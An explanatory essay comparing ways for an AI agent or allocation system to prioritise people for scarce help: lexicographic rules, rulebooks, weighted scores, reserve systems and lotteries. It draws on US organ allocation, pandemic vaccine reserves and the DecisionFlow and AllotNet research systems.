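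Suppose a designer puts urgency and benefit at the top without ranking either above the other, followed by priority for children over adults, and then by waiting time. B ranks above C because B's age counts for more than C's longer wait. A and B are not comparable, since A is better on urgency and B is better on benefit. The rulebook therefore permits the agent to help either A or B, so it no longer requires the bad choice but still allows it. D, E and F are not comparable either, so the agent may help any of them.

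To act, the agent needs a way to settle the choices that the rulebook leaves open. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), Wongpiromsarn ranks all the rules in a single order before computing a plan. This order never contradicts a preference in the original rulebook, but it can determine the outcome. In the example, ranking urgency above benefit leads back to A, while the reverse ranking leads to B.

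Leaving some priorities open can help divide responsibility. Konstantin Slutsky, who developed rulebooks with Wongpiromsarn and Emilio Frazzoli, explains in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* that the law could set a few basic priorities and manufacturers could add others consistent with them. For example, the law might put avoiding harm to people and property first, but leave open whether staying in lane matters more than keeping away from the kerb.

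Adding one priority can change what a car does. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes a car that cannot avoid a collision. The car takes one path if at-fault collisions count the same as collisions caused by others, and a different path if avoiding at-fault collisions has priority.

Wongpiromsarn also gives each rule a threshold for acceptable risk. In one example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding a collision comes first and keeping to the lane second. Keeping traffic moving and keeping passengers comfortable rank equally last.

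| Option | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Chance of a collision | Lower rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 0.1% | none |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 1% | traffic flow |
| Brake hard | 2% | 0% | traffic flow, comfort |
| Move one metre sideways | 0.1% | 0% | lane keeping |

Slowing down gently makes a collision more likely, because some pedestrians take it as a signal to cross. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps going, since doing so breaks no other rule. If the designer accepts no chance, the car brakes hard, or moves sideways if the designer allows it to leave the lane by a metre. Two cars with the same order of rules can therefore behave very differently if their tolerances differ.

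### Strata

*Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) presents the Multi-valued Action Reasoning System (MARS), which allows compensation between some values but not others. MARS sorts values into layers called strata. In one version, an action scores +1 for each value it promotes, −1 for each value it works against, and 0 for the rest. The system adds up the scores within each stratum and compares the totals lexicographically, from the top stratum down.

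Badea's example is Hal, a diabetic who will die without insulin and could take some from Carla, who also needs it. If only Hal's life is in the top stratum, then under the system he should take the insulin. If both lives are in the top stratum, taking the insulin and leaving it each protect one life and endanger the other, so both actions total zero. Property rights, in the next stratum, then break the tie, and Hal should not take it.

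Badea also allows graded scores and weights. Suppose urgency and benefit share the top stratum with equal weight, and the next stratum puts children before adults. A's total is 0.83, while B and C tie at 1.50, and B comes first because B is a child. D, E and F have totals of 0.91, 1.07 and 1.23, so the agent prefers F, then E, then D, without a cycle.

This solves both problems, but only by using a weighted score in the top stratum, so the designer has to choose weights after all. Small differences can still decide between strata. If C's total were 1.51, C would come before B and age would not count.

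### Priorities that change with the case

Strata and rulebooks still apply the same priorities in every situation. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, criticise a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues for doing this. The method trains agents to follow a complete order of values. In their example, someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner but could save a drowning child instead, and the child's welfare clearly matters more than the promise. Most philosophers, they argue, accept that the order of importance can reverse in other situations. For instance, an important promise might outweigh a child's grazed knee.

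A defender of fixed orders could divide welfare into separate values, with saving lives first, keeping promises second and treating minor injuries third. This order gives the right answer in both cases. But the designer then needs a boundary between serious and minor injuries, and probably another between important and trivial promises, which is the same problem that bands have.

Knoks and Slavkovik also object to where the method can rank the agent's own task. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues treat achieving the task as one more ethical value, which can't be ranked first but can be ranked above some of the others. An agent trained this way will sometimes put its task before a moral consideration.

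Another approach makes the priorities conditional. In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) use a type of model that can represent conditional preferences, such as preferring red wine to white if the meal includes meat. They asked people when it is acceptable to cut in line, and their model predicted the answers better than most standard machine-learning methods. The result suggests that people's exceptions to a familiar rule follow a pattern that a program can represent, but it doesn't show which exceptions an agent should make.

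An agent can also learn its priorities from individual cases. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, simulated a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. The robot can learn that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and that a person on the bridge is a reason not to push past them. When it cannot fulfil both duties, it follows the one with higher priority. When it makes a mistake, a "moral judge" corrects it, and the robot adds a new reason or priority. The judge could represent a group of people affected by the robot.

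If a robot learns priorities from a judge's corrections, its designers don't have to rank every pair of duties in advance, but a priority learned in one case may be wrong in another. Dargasz considers it arguably sound for a robot that has learned to put rescue first to push someone off a bridge in order to save a drowning person. If the robot applied the same priority with five people on the bridge, it could push all five into the water to save one. A judge could correct that mistake, but unless the training included such a case, the correction would come only after the robot had made it.

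Designers who make priorities depend on the case must also decide what counts as a case. If the priorities depend on which two people the agent is comparing, cycles can return. An agent that puts benefit first when two people's urgency is within 0.05, and urgency first otherwise, has the same circular preferences about D, E and F as an agent with a tolerance. If the priorities depend on the whole situation, each list of people has a consistent ranking, but a small change in the situation can reverse it. For instance, if the agent puts benefit first when more than ten people are waiting, the arrival of an eleventh person can change which of the first ten it helps.

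## What does a weighted score do instead?

With a weighted score, every criterion counts in every choice, and the person with the highest total comes first. A large benefit can therefore make up for slightly lower urgency, but the designer has to decide how much benefit is worth how much urgency.

### Scoring A, B and C

If vₖ(x) is person x's value on criterion k, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion, the score is

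S(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x).

With weights of 1 on urgency and benefit and no other criteria, A scores 0.83 and B and C score 1.50 each, as they did in the top stratum of MARS. A gains only 0.01 over B and C for being more urgent, while they gain 0.68 over A from their larger benefit.

To separate B from C, a designer could add 0.05 for a child and 0.10 for each hour of waiting. B then scores about 1.617 and C 1.600, so B comes first. C has waited 20 minutes longer than B and would come first if that gap exceeded 30 minutes. Under these weights, being a child counts as much as 30 minutes of waiting or five percentage points of benefit, and the designer has to defend those figures.

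The effect of a weight also depends on the scale used. Suppose the person who has waited longest gets 0.10 points for waiting, the others get points in proportion to that wait, and a child gets only 0.02. C then leads B by 1.600 to 1.587. If the agent finds a fourth person who has waited four hours, C's points for waiting fall from 0.100 to 0.025 and B's from 0.067 to 0.017, so B overtakes C. Giving a fixed number of points per hour avoids this.

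### What adding takes for granted

A weighted score adds the criteria together, so a point on one criterion counts the same whatever the person's values on the others. This is wrong for urgency and benefit. Suppose G has an urgency of 0.90 and a benefit of zero, and H has 0.40 on both. With equal weights, G scores 0.90 and H scores 0.80, so the agent goes to G even though it cannot help G.

Giving benefit more weight corrects the order in some cases but not others. H comes before G once benefit counts more than 1.25 times as much as urgency, but someone with 0.10 on both would come before G only if benefit counted more than eight times as much. Multiplying the two values instead gives G a score of zero and H a score of 0.16. The designer could also exclude anyone whose benefit is below a set minimum.

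Overlapping criteria cause a different error. Young people usually have more years of life to gain, so a score that gives points for both youth and expected years gained counts much of the same advantage twice. The designer may want that, but the weight assigned to age will understate how much age affects the score.

### Where the weights come from

The weights can come from people's stated judgements. In early 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which writes the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States, collected such judgements for a planned kidney score. According to the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the network, participants saw two criteria at a time and chose the more important one, assuming all else was equal.

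This method is called the Analytic Hierarchy Process. In its standard form, people also say how many times more important one criterion is than another. If benefit is twice as important as urgency, and urgency is three times as important as waiting, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Someone who then rates benefit only four times as important as waiting has contradicted themselves, and the method finds the weights that best fit all three answers.

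It is hard to say whether distance matters more than blood type without knowing whether the distance is 100 miles or 1,000. The network's committees therefore decide separately how many points each distance or blood type should earn.

Choice experiments avoid that difficulty by showing people whole cases. Researchers then look for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. In the usual model, the probability of choosing x over y is

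e^S(x) / (e^S(x) + e^S(y)).

With the equal weights above, B scores 0.67 higher than A, so the model predicts that people will choose B about 66% of the time. If 95% of them chose B, the researchers would need weights about 4.4 times as large to match that rate.

A single set of fitted weights can misrepresent a divided population. *AllotNet*, the software that scores households for humanitarian aid, uses a version of this model with eight sets of weights over seven criteria, mixed according to facts such as a participant's language, country and assigned role. According to the paper, using only one set could average many cultures' judgements into a rule that none of them holds.

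Weights can also come from data on outcomes. From 2005 to 2023, the US score for lung patients was based on the days a patient could expect to live in the first year after a transplant, minus twice the days they could expect to live in a year without one. This amounts to adding benefit and urgency with equal weights, as in the example. We can estimate both numbers of days from survival records, but we can't use those records to establish that two is the right multiplier.

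### From distance zones to a lung score

Before 2023, the network generally offered lungs first to suitable candidates within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, and used this score to rank people within that zone. This was a lexicographic rule with distance bands near the top, so someone close to death 251 miles away could come after a much healthier candidate at 249 miles.

In December 2018, the network's board approved continuous distribution for all organs. This framework ranks candidates by points and removes the hard boundaries between categories, according to OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*. Lung allocation changed first, in March 2023, when the Composite Allocation Score took effect. Two extra miles now lower a candidate's score by a tiny part of a point instead of moving the candidate out of the first group.

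The score has five parts. In 2026 the network raised the weight of the last part, placement efficiency, which favours candidates closer to the donor, and cut the other four proportionally. The right-hand column reflects that cut.

| Part of the lung score | Maximum points in 2023 | After the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival without a transplant) | 25 | about 23.6 |
| Survival after a transplant | 25 | about 23.6 |
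| Biology that makes a match harder to find | 15 | about 14.2 |
| Access, mainly for children | 25 | about 23.6 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

Early results of the 2023 change look good. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (Krynychka and Hartwig, 2026) reviews analyses that found higher transplant rates. MedPath, a news site, reports a conference study of 24,368 patients listed since 2015 in which deaths on the waiting list fell by 75%. That figure calls for caution because the study includes years under rules that the network had already replaced in 2017, and a comparison over time can't separate the effect of the score from the effects of other changes, such as changes in the supply of usable lungs.

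The later change has been much more controversial. According to HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*, the change is meant to shorten the distance lungs travel, simplify allocation and improve compliance with the rules. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group writing with the support of 17 others, objected that the network's lung committee had unanimously opposed it. Its letter cites modelling, done for the committee, that predicted more deaths on the waiting list, particularly among people hardest to match because of blood type or short stature.

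The proportional cut keeps the other four parts in the same ratio to one another but makes each worth less relative to distance. Suppose a distant candidate leads by 8 points on those four parts and a nearby one leads by 7 on placement, so the distant candidate would come first by one point under the 2023 weights. If their ratings stayed the same under the new weights, the distant candidate's lead would shrink to about 7.6 points and the nearby candidate's would grow to 10.5, so the nearby candidate would get the lungs. Real cases will differ somewhat because the network also replaced the scale for rating distance.

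### The other organs in late 2026

The network still allocates only lungs this way. Its kidney and pancreas committees began work in 2020, chose their criteria, collected the public's judgements and ordered two rounds of simulations. In September 2023 the board told them to also consider how a score would affect the number of donated organs that go unused. The committees have not yet released a policy proposal for public comment.

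In July 2025 HRSA stopped new work on these plans. According to its *Modernization in Action* (2025), the agency wanted the network to deal first with allocation out of sequence, which happens when an organ goes to someone further down the list and people above them are skipped. The other scores could still come into use, according to a committee meeting summary by OPTN (2025), but their problems must be solved and the money found. OPTN (2026) reports that at a board meeting in March, the group responsible for the out-of-sequence problem was moving on from its assessment. HRSA does not appear to have announced a restart since.

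Heart transplant candidates are still sorted into six ordered categories of urgency. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes a study in which Grace Lyden and colleagues tested a possible replacement, a continuous score based on five laboratory results and four kinds of treatment device. In pairs where one candidate soon died without a transplant and the other didn't, the score ranked the candidate who died higher about 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the categories.

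The researchers then used the score to re-rank the candidates for 45,530 donor hearts. The top-ranked candidate's risk of dying within six weeks without a transplant was 15.7%, compared with 11.2% before the re-ranking, so the score is better at finding the most urgent candidates. One of the researchers expects it would also save more lives, but that depends in part on how well those sicker patients do with a new heart.

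### Principles without weights

The complete lives system is meant to combine several principles without ranking them or using a formula. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) proposed it in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* after examining eight simple principles and finding none sufficient alone. They rejected first come, first served because it lets wealth affect who gets treatment, and helping the sickest first because they considered it inherently flawed. They also criticised the points systems then used to allocate organs as open to corruption and sensitive to irrelevant facts.

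Their own system gives priority to younger people who have not yet lived a complete life, and the highest priority to those aged about 15 to 40. It also considers prognosis and the number of lives saved, and uses lotteries. In a public health emergency, it adds instrumental value, giving priority to people who can help save others, such as vaccine workers.

Samuel Kerstein and Greg Bognar objected in *Complete Lives in the Balance* (2010) that the complete lives system has no method for balancing its principles when they conflict. Suppose a 20-year-old has a 30% chance of surviving with treatment and a 55-year-old has a 60% chance. Prioritising youth favours the 20-year-old, while saving the most lives favours the 55-year-old. The system doesn't specify how much younger a patient must be to make up for a chance of survival that is 30 percentage points lower.

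A defender could reply that no formula can replace judgement here, a view Rawls called intuitionism. That may be acceptable for a hospital committee that can discuss each case, although two committees could rank the same patients differently. A program couldn't follow the system until someone supplied the missing weights or put the principles in order.

### DecisionFlow: weights chosen case by case

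A language model can supply the weights itself, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, built a method around this idea. The model works through a written scenario in four steps:

1. It lists the possible actions, such as treating one patient or another, and the attributes that bear on them, such as the severity of an injury.
2. It gives each attribute a weight for each action and drops those with little weight. In the medical tests, the cut-off was 0.3.
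3. It turns the descriptions into numbers, adds up the weighted values and notes any constraints that rule an action out.
4. It picks the permitted action with the highest total and explains the choice.

The total for action i is Σ wᵢⱼrᵢⱼ, where rᵢⱼ is the value of attribute j for that action and wᵢⱼ is its weight. Unlike in an ordinary weighted score, the weight depends on the action as well as the attribute, so the same attribute can count for more with one patient than with another. If two patients both have a severity of 0.8, but the model weights severity at 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other, severity adds 0.72 to the first total and 0.48 to the second.

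Chen and colleagues tested DecisionFlow on 200 triage scenarios, which they developed from 62 in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024). In each test, they told the model to show a high or low level of a trait such as fairness or willingness to follow protocol. With GPT-4o, DecisionFlow matched the instruction in 79% of cases, compared with 69% for the best of the simpler prompting methods. The gain was smallest with Llama 3.1 8B, where DecisionFlow scored 64.4% against 64.0%.

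These figures measure how closely a model followed its instructions. A model instructed to show low fairness scores higher for favouring a friend, so a high score doesn't show that it treated the right patient.

Three people also checked 80 cases step by step and found the most errors in weighting and filtering. Sometimes the model assigned a poor value or discarded a fact it needed. In another case, it scored one option 1.26 and the other 1.17, then chose the second. A designer can prevent this last kind of error by having ordinary software do the arithmetic, but that won't prevent the others.

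### AllotNet: the neediest households and the cheapest gains

An accurate score can still have little influence if something else determines how the budget is spent. Of the 1,000 synthetic households with AllotNet's best moral scores, 38.4% received aid, compared with 40.2% of all households with a shortfall in their basic budget.

The cause is a second calculation. For each household the software considers up to 81 aid plans, which differ in amount, duration, frequency and form, such as cash or food. It predicts how far each plan would reduce the household's needs, weights those reductions, and discounts gains that are unlikely to last. It then divides the result, which it treats as welfare, by the plan's cost, and funds the plans with the most welfare per dollar until the money runs out. Three households show the effect:

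| Rank by moral score | Share of basic budget missing | Cost of plan | Welfare from plan | Welfare per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | $125 | 0.343 | 0.274 |
| 281 | 97% | no aid | – | – |
| 221,544 | 6% | $40 | 0.370 | 0.922 |

The household ranked 281st needed $272 a month for basic expenses, about three and a half times as much as the one ranked 4th. The household ranked 221,544th had almost no shortfall, so a small payment could close it.

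The calculation disadvantages large households in particular because it counts a household's needs once, however many people live there. Under AllotNet's cost formula, eight adults need about 3.25 times as much money as two. Closing the same proportional gap counts as the same welfare gain for both households, so helping the eight looks about 3.25 times less efficient. If the software multiplied welfare by the number of people, helping the eight would look about 23% more efficient than helping the two, leaving aside fixed costs.

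The judgements used to train the moral score were also synthetic, so the test shows how the two calculations interact but not what real people value. As a safeguard, AllotNet allows the software only to build a queue for human review, not to reject anyone. But a household without a plan still gets nothing unless a reviewer notices it and finds the money.

### Objections to scoring

Critics often call weights arbitrary, because nobody can show that a child's priority is worth exactly 0.05 rather than 0.06. This objection is serious where the ranking depends on the exact weights, as in the dispute over lungs, but a designer can test whether it does. B beats A unless urgency counts at least 68 times as much as benefit, so people who disagree widely about the weights can still agree on B. Among D, E and F, the three people who produced the cycle, F comes first whenever benefit counts more than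 a fifth as much as urgency. The transplant network has a public tool that shows how changing the weights would alter a list of sample patients. A strict order needs defending too, and it is a far more extreme judgement than any weight.

Adding scores also lets many minor advantages outweigh a grave need. Suppose one person has an urgency of 0.90 and a benefit of 0.60, for a total of 1.50. Another has 0.50 and 0.40, but also meets seven minor criteria worth 0.10 each, and so wins with 1.60. A designer can prevent this by capping the minor criteria at 0.30 in total, which reduces the second person's score to 1.20. The minor criteria can then change the outcome only when two people's main scores are less than 0.30 apart. The smaller the cap, the closer these criteria come to being tiebreakers. DecisionFlow's cut-off for small weights has a similar effect, but it may also remove facts that matter.

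Scores can also hide discrimination, because a biased input isn't visible in the total. For years, American hospitals estimated kidney function with an equation that included race. It made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than they were, so these patients started accumulating waiting time later. In 2023 the transplant network required hospitals to correct the records. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) describes a study which found that 21,119 candidates had received a correction by June 2025. The median correction was 1.7 years, and transplants among Black candidates initially rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings.

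A lexicographic rule that used the same waiting times would have had the same bias. An explicit formula at least lets someone find the faulty term and work out what each patient lost. Removing terms for group membership isn't enough to prevent bias, though. AllotNet's operational scoring has no such terms, but its allocator still disadvantages large households, which may be more common in some communities than others.

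### Minimum requirements and vetoes

A designer who likes compensation in general may still want to limit it by setting a minimum requirement, which excludes some candidates before the weighted score ranks the rest. With a minimum benefit of 0.05, neither A nor G qualifies, so the agent no longer goes to G merely because G is in great danger. The sharp boundary at 0.05 does less harm than a boundary on urgency, because everyone just below it has little to gain. DecisionFlow's constraints similarly rule out actions before the totals determine the choice.

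A veto compares people with one another instead of with a fixed level. For example, the designer could let the higher score win unless the other person is ahead by more than 0.30 on urgency. This protects people in much greater danger, but it can bring back cycles:

| Person | Urgency | Benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| K | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| L | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |

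K ranks above J and L ranks above K on their total scores. But J is 0.35 more urgent than L, so the veto ranks J above L, which creates a cycle. A minimum requirement can't create one, because whether a person meets it doesn't depend on who else is waiting.

A later version of AllotNet adds an eligibility gate that admits only the 15% or 30% of households with the best moral scores, depending on the setting. It then spends the budget within that group by welfare per dollar. Either setting would have excluded the household ranked 221,544th. The household ranked 281st would have qualified but would still have had to compete with households that cost less to help.

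## What do reserved places and lotteries do instead?

A weighted score and a lexicographic rule both turn several criteria into one ranking, which the agent uses for everything it hands out. A reserve system instead divides the supply into shares and gives each share its own priority order. A lottery gives people chances of getting help, so someone with a weaker claim may still receive it.

### The case against a single ranking

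Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments*, proposed reserve systems early in the COVID-19 pandemic. One of their main examples is priority for health workers. Task forces in New York and Minnesota considered giving these workers some priority for ventilators, because those who recover can help save others. Both gave up the idea because, in a severe shortage, it might have left no ventilators for anyone else, including children.

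Pathak and colleagues blame this on the single ranking, not on the aim of favouring health workers. With a reserve, a state could set aside two of every ten ventilators for health workers and leave the other eight open to everyone.

Indiana CTSI, a medical research institute, contrasts the proposal with guidelines that rank patients by points and use a factor such as occupation only to break ties. If such a guideline put occupation first, health workers would go ahead of everyone else. A fixed order of criteria allows nothing between these extremes, but a reserve can be any size, so it can give health workers an intermediate degree of priority.

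A single ranking also can't guarantee the makeup of the group that receives help. Pathak and colleagues imagine a pandemic so deadly that a government wants at least 40% of ventilators to go to women and at least 40% to men. No score based only on each patient's own characteristics can ensure this, because the result depends on who else is in the queue.

A single score may be a good choice if the only aim is to save the most lives. Reserves also require judgement. A designer who avoids deciding how many points a nurse deserves must still decide whether to reserve 10% or 20% of the places for nurses.

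### Filling ten places

Suppose an agent has ten places to give out, six by urgency and four by benefit. It proceeds as follows:

1. It ranks everyone by urgency and, separately, by benefit.
2. It fills one set of places from the top of the matching list.
3. It removes the people it has just served from the other list.
4. It fills the remaining places from the top of that list.

The designer has to choose which set the agent fills first. The table shows the results for twelve people, numbered from most to least urgent.

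| Person | Urgency | Benefit | Urgency places filled first | Benefit places filled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | urgency place | benefit place |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | urgency place | benefit place |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.10 | urgency place | urgency place |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.15 | urgency place | urgency place |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.05 | urgency place | urgency place |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.20 | urgency place | urgency place |
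| 7 | 0.65 | 0.12 | none | urgency place |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.08 | none | urgency place |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.50 | benefit place | benefit place |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | benefit place | benefit place |
| 11 | 0.45 | 0.40 | benefit place | none |
| 12 | 0.40 | 0.35 | benefit place | none |

The agent saves fewer lives on average if it fills the benefit places first. Persons 11 and 12 then go without, and it saves an average of 2.80 lives. If it fills the urgency places first, persons 7 and 8 go without, and it saves an average of 3.35.

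This is because persons 1 and 2 are near the top of both lists. They don't care which kind of place they get, but it matters to everyone below them. If they take benefit places, only two are left that could go to people whose urgency alone would not get them in. Those two go to persons 9 and 10, who would have been served anyway if all ten places had gone by urgency, so the benefit reserve has no effect.

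Pathak and colleagues prove more generally that a category becomes more selective the earlier it is filled. In this example, the lowest benefit that earns a benefit place is 0.45 if the agent fills those places first and 0.35 if it fills them last.

They also set three requirements for a reserve system. Nobody may receive a place they are ineligible for, no place may stay empty while an eligible person goes without one, and nobody may go without a place while someone lower in a category's order receives one of that category's places. Both outcomes in the table meet all three requirements, so the requirements don't determine which category should come first.

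### How Boston cancelled its own reserve

*Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2023) illustrates the same effect with an example of 100 men and 100 women. Each group has one person at every test score from 1 to 100, and 30 of the 100 available places are reserved for women. If the 70 open places are filled first, women receive 65 places in all. If the reserved places are filled first, the highest-scoring women take them, and women receive 50 places in all, the same number as with no reserve.

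Economists call the first method "over and above" because the reserved places add to those the group wins in open competition. The second is a "minimum guarantee", which helps the group only if it would otherwise get fewer places than are reserved for it.

In 1999 Boston decided to give children who lived nearby priority for half of the seats at each public school, as a compromise between supporters of neighbourhood schools and supporters of wider choice. From 2005 its software treated each school as two halves and considered local children for the neighbourhood half before the open half. Local children with good lottery numbers took the neighbourhood seats, so the remaining local children had to compete for the open half with worse numbers. The results were very similar to those of a system with no neighbourhood priority.

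Sönmez and his co-authors told officials about the problem in January 2013, well into a city-wide argument about school assignment. Officials then argued for a compromise that would fill half of the neighbourhood seats before the open seats and the other half after them. The city phased out neighbourhood priority in a reform that year.

The mistake lasted because nobody could see it in the stated policy, since "half of the seats" was accurate throughout. An agent's designer should therefore test a reserve by running the allocation with and without it and comparing who is served.

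### Reserves in the pandemic

Hospitals did not adopt the proposal for ventilators, its original purpose. Reserves were much more successful with vaccines and drugs. Sönmez, who helped design several of the systems, reports that at least 12 US states and several large cities used reserves for vaccines between December 2020 and May 2021.

The health districts of Richmond and Henrico in Virginia came close to the full model. They set aside 50% of doses for people aged 65 and over, 23% for front-line workers, 23% for younger people with other illnesses, and 4% for people in shared care settings or remaining from an earlier phase. Priorities differed between the shares. Lack of health insurance, for example, raised a person's priority only among younger people with other illnesses.

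In February 2021, Connecticut reserved 10% of doses for vulnerable communities, over and above their share of the rest. In March it switched to a minimum guarantee of 25%. Which policy gives these communities more depends on the share they would have received without a reserve. If that share is 25%, the guarantee adds nothing, while the 10% reserve raises it to 32.5%. If it is only 5%, the guarantee raises it to 25% and the 10% reserve raises it to 14.5%.

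Massachusetts used a reserve to allocate monoclonal antibodies, an early COVID-19 treatment. The state filled an open share of 80% first, then a 20% share reserved for patients from socially vulnerable areas or towns with many infections. Within each share, patients who were at least 65 or had a body mass index of 35 or more came first in a short lexicographic order, and a lottery decided among patients in the same tier.

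According to Sönmez, doctors who ran this system at the Mass General Brigham hospitals found that it increased access for vulnerable patients. This is good evidence that a hospital can run a reserve under pressure and that the reserve can reach the intended group. It doesn't show whether the reserve saved more lives than another rule would have.

### Equal and weighted lotteries

An equal lottery gives everyone the same chance. A weighted lottery gives each person a chance in proportion to the strength of their claim. If wᵢ is the strength of person i's claim, then

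chance of i = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

If benefit measures the strength of a claim, then A, B and C have claims of 0.02, 0.70 and 0.70, which add up to 1.42. A's chance is 0.02 / 1.42, or about 1.4%, and B and C have about 49.3% each.

| Method | A's chance | B's chance | C's chance | Lives saved in 100 such choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic rule, urgency first | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2 |
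| Equal lottery | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 47 |
| Lottery weighted by benefit | 1.4% | 49.3% | 49.3% | 69 |
| Highest weighted score | 0% | 100% | 0% | 70 |

Over 100 choices, the weighted lottery saves only about one fewer life than always helping B. It also responds gradually to small changes. If A's benefit rose from 0.02 to 0.03, A's chance would rise from 1.4% to 2.1%, whereas a tiny change in urgency can reverse the lexicographic rule's choice.

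These results depend on what counts as a claim. If the designer measured claims by urgency, A would have a 33.6% chance and B and C 33.2% each, and the lottery would save about as many lives as one with equal chances. A designer who wanted to count urgency, benefit and age would need to combine them into a single measure of strength, which brings back the weights of a scoring system.

Many weak claims can also outweigh a few strong ones. Suppose 70 people like A, each with a benefit of 0.02, are waiting with B and C. Those 70 claims add up to 1.40, the same as B's and C's together, so half the time the agent would go to someone it could barely help. Requiring a minimum benefit to enter the lottery would prevent this.

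### Fairness and its critics

The philosopher John Broome gave the best-known argument for lotteries. He held that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to the strength of those claims. When a resource can't be divided, the agent can give each person a proportional chance of getting it, which Broome regarded as a partial substitute for a proportional share. He accepted that fairness must be weighed against other things, including how much good the resource will do.

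Roberto Fumagalli disputes this in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*. He argues that decision-makers should usually give the resource directly to whoever has the strongest claim. On some accounts of fairness, a person has nothing to complain about when the resource goes to someone with a much stronger claim. A chance of getting the resource also doesn't satisfy anyone's claim by itself. A patient who had a 49% chance of a ventilator and lost the draw is no better off than one who had no chance.

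The disagreement is widest when claims are close. Fumagalli considers one pair of patients whose claims would justify chances of 99% and 1%, and another pair at 51% and 49%. Supporters of lotteries can agree to treat the stronger claimant directly in the first pair, because the other person loses so little. In the second pair, they object that direct treatment gives no chance to someone with an almost equal claim. Fumagalli replies that this objection assumes what it needs to prove, that fairness requires giving that person a 49% chance. He adds that supporters give no clear test of when two claims are close enough for a lottery.

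In the running example, Broome's argument gives little support for including A in a draw, since A would lose a chance of only 1.4%. It supports a draw between B and C, whose benefits are equal, much more strongly. Leaving A out and tossing a coin between B and C would save 70 lives in 100 such choices, as many as the weighted score would. But someone would first have to decide that B's age and C's longer wait don't count.

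Lotteries can also be defended as a way to prevent discrimination, because a random draw keeps bad reasons, such as a preference for one race or social class, out of the decision. Some disability advocates favoured random selection in the pandemic because they feared that rules based on the chance of survival would sacrifice disabled people.

Fumagalli answers that prejudice can enter before the draw, through the weights or the decision about who qualifies. Other rules have safeguards too, such as hiding patients' race and wealth from the people who rank them. An equal lottery also can't correct an existing disadvantage, while a weighted lottery or a direct rule can be designed to. These are good replies to the claim that lotteries are always less biased, but they are less convincing where nobody knows that an estimate is biased. For example, if an agent always slightly underestimates one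 district's urgency, a lottery weighted by urgency lowers the residents' chances only a little, while ranking by urgency passes them over in every close case.

Lotteries can also lead to more deaths, as they did in the simulation by Herington and colleagues. *A Model of Supply-Chain Decisions for Resource Sharing* (2020) describes an earlier comparison of four rules. Of the four, treating the least serious cases first was the most efficient, but random selection better balanced efficiency with ethical aims.

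How often the draw takes place also matters. In their ventilator simulation, Walsh and colleagues included a lottery that reassigned the machines at random every day. If there were one ventilator for every two patients, someone who needed one for five days would have a 3% chance of getting one on all five days. A single draw for the whole course of treatment would interrupt fewer patients' care.

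### An agent with one place to give

A reserve system works much better for distributing 1,000 vaccine doses than for a robot that must choose among A, B and C now, because the robot has only one unit of help and can't allocate 60% of it by urgency and 40% by benefit.

The agent could instead apply the shares over time, making six of every ten choices by urgency and four by benefit, and keeping count of each. If it faced people like A, B and C each time, it would help someone like A on 60 occasions out of 100 and save about 29 lives. That is far better than the two lives saved by a strict order with urgency first, but the 60 choices made by urgency would be just as bad as before, because a reserve only limits how often a criterion is used.

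Keeping a record creates other problems. Whether B lives could depend on whether the robot chose by urgency or by benefit an hour earlier, which B's family would find hard to accept. Several robots would need to share one record, because otherwise they might all be on an urgency turn at the same disaster. The robot would need no record if it chose its criterion at random each time, with a 60% chance of urgency, but the reserve would then become a lottery between rules that gives A a 60% chance of being helped.

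A lottery works for a single choice and takes almost no time once the agent has its estimates. But people need to be able to check the draw, or an operator could secretly rerun it until the preferred person won. Computers usually produce random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. A designer could deposit a secret seed with an independent body and have the agent record the candidates and their chances before each draw. An inspector could then repeat the draw. Ordinary software should run the draw, since some language models in the kidney experiments favoured whoever was labelled "Patient A".

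The agent also needs a rule for people it finds after the draw. Suppose it has drawn B and then discovers a fourth person with a benefit of 0.58, which raises the total to 2.00. It can switch to the new person with a probability of 0.58 / 2.00, or 29%, and otherwise continue to B. Everyone then has the same chance as if the agent had known about all four from the start. But each switch adds travelling time, so the designer may want to rule out switching once the agent is close to someone.

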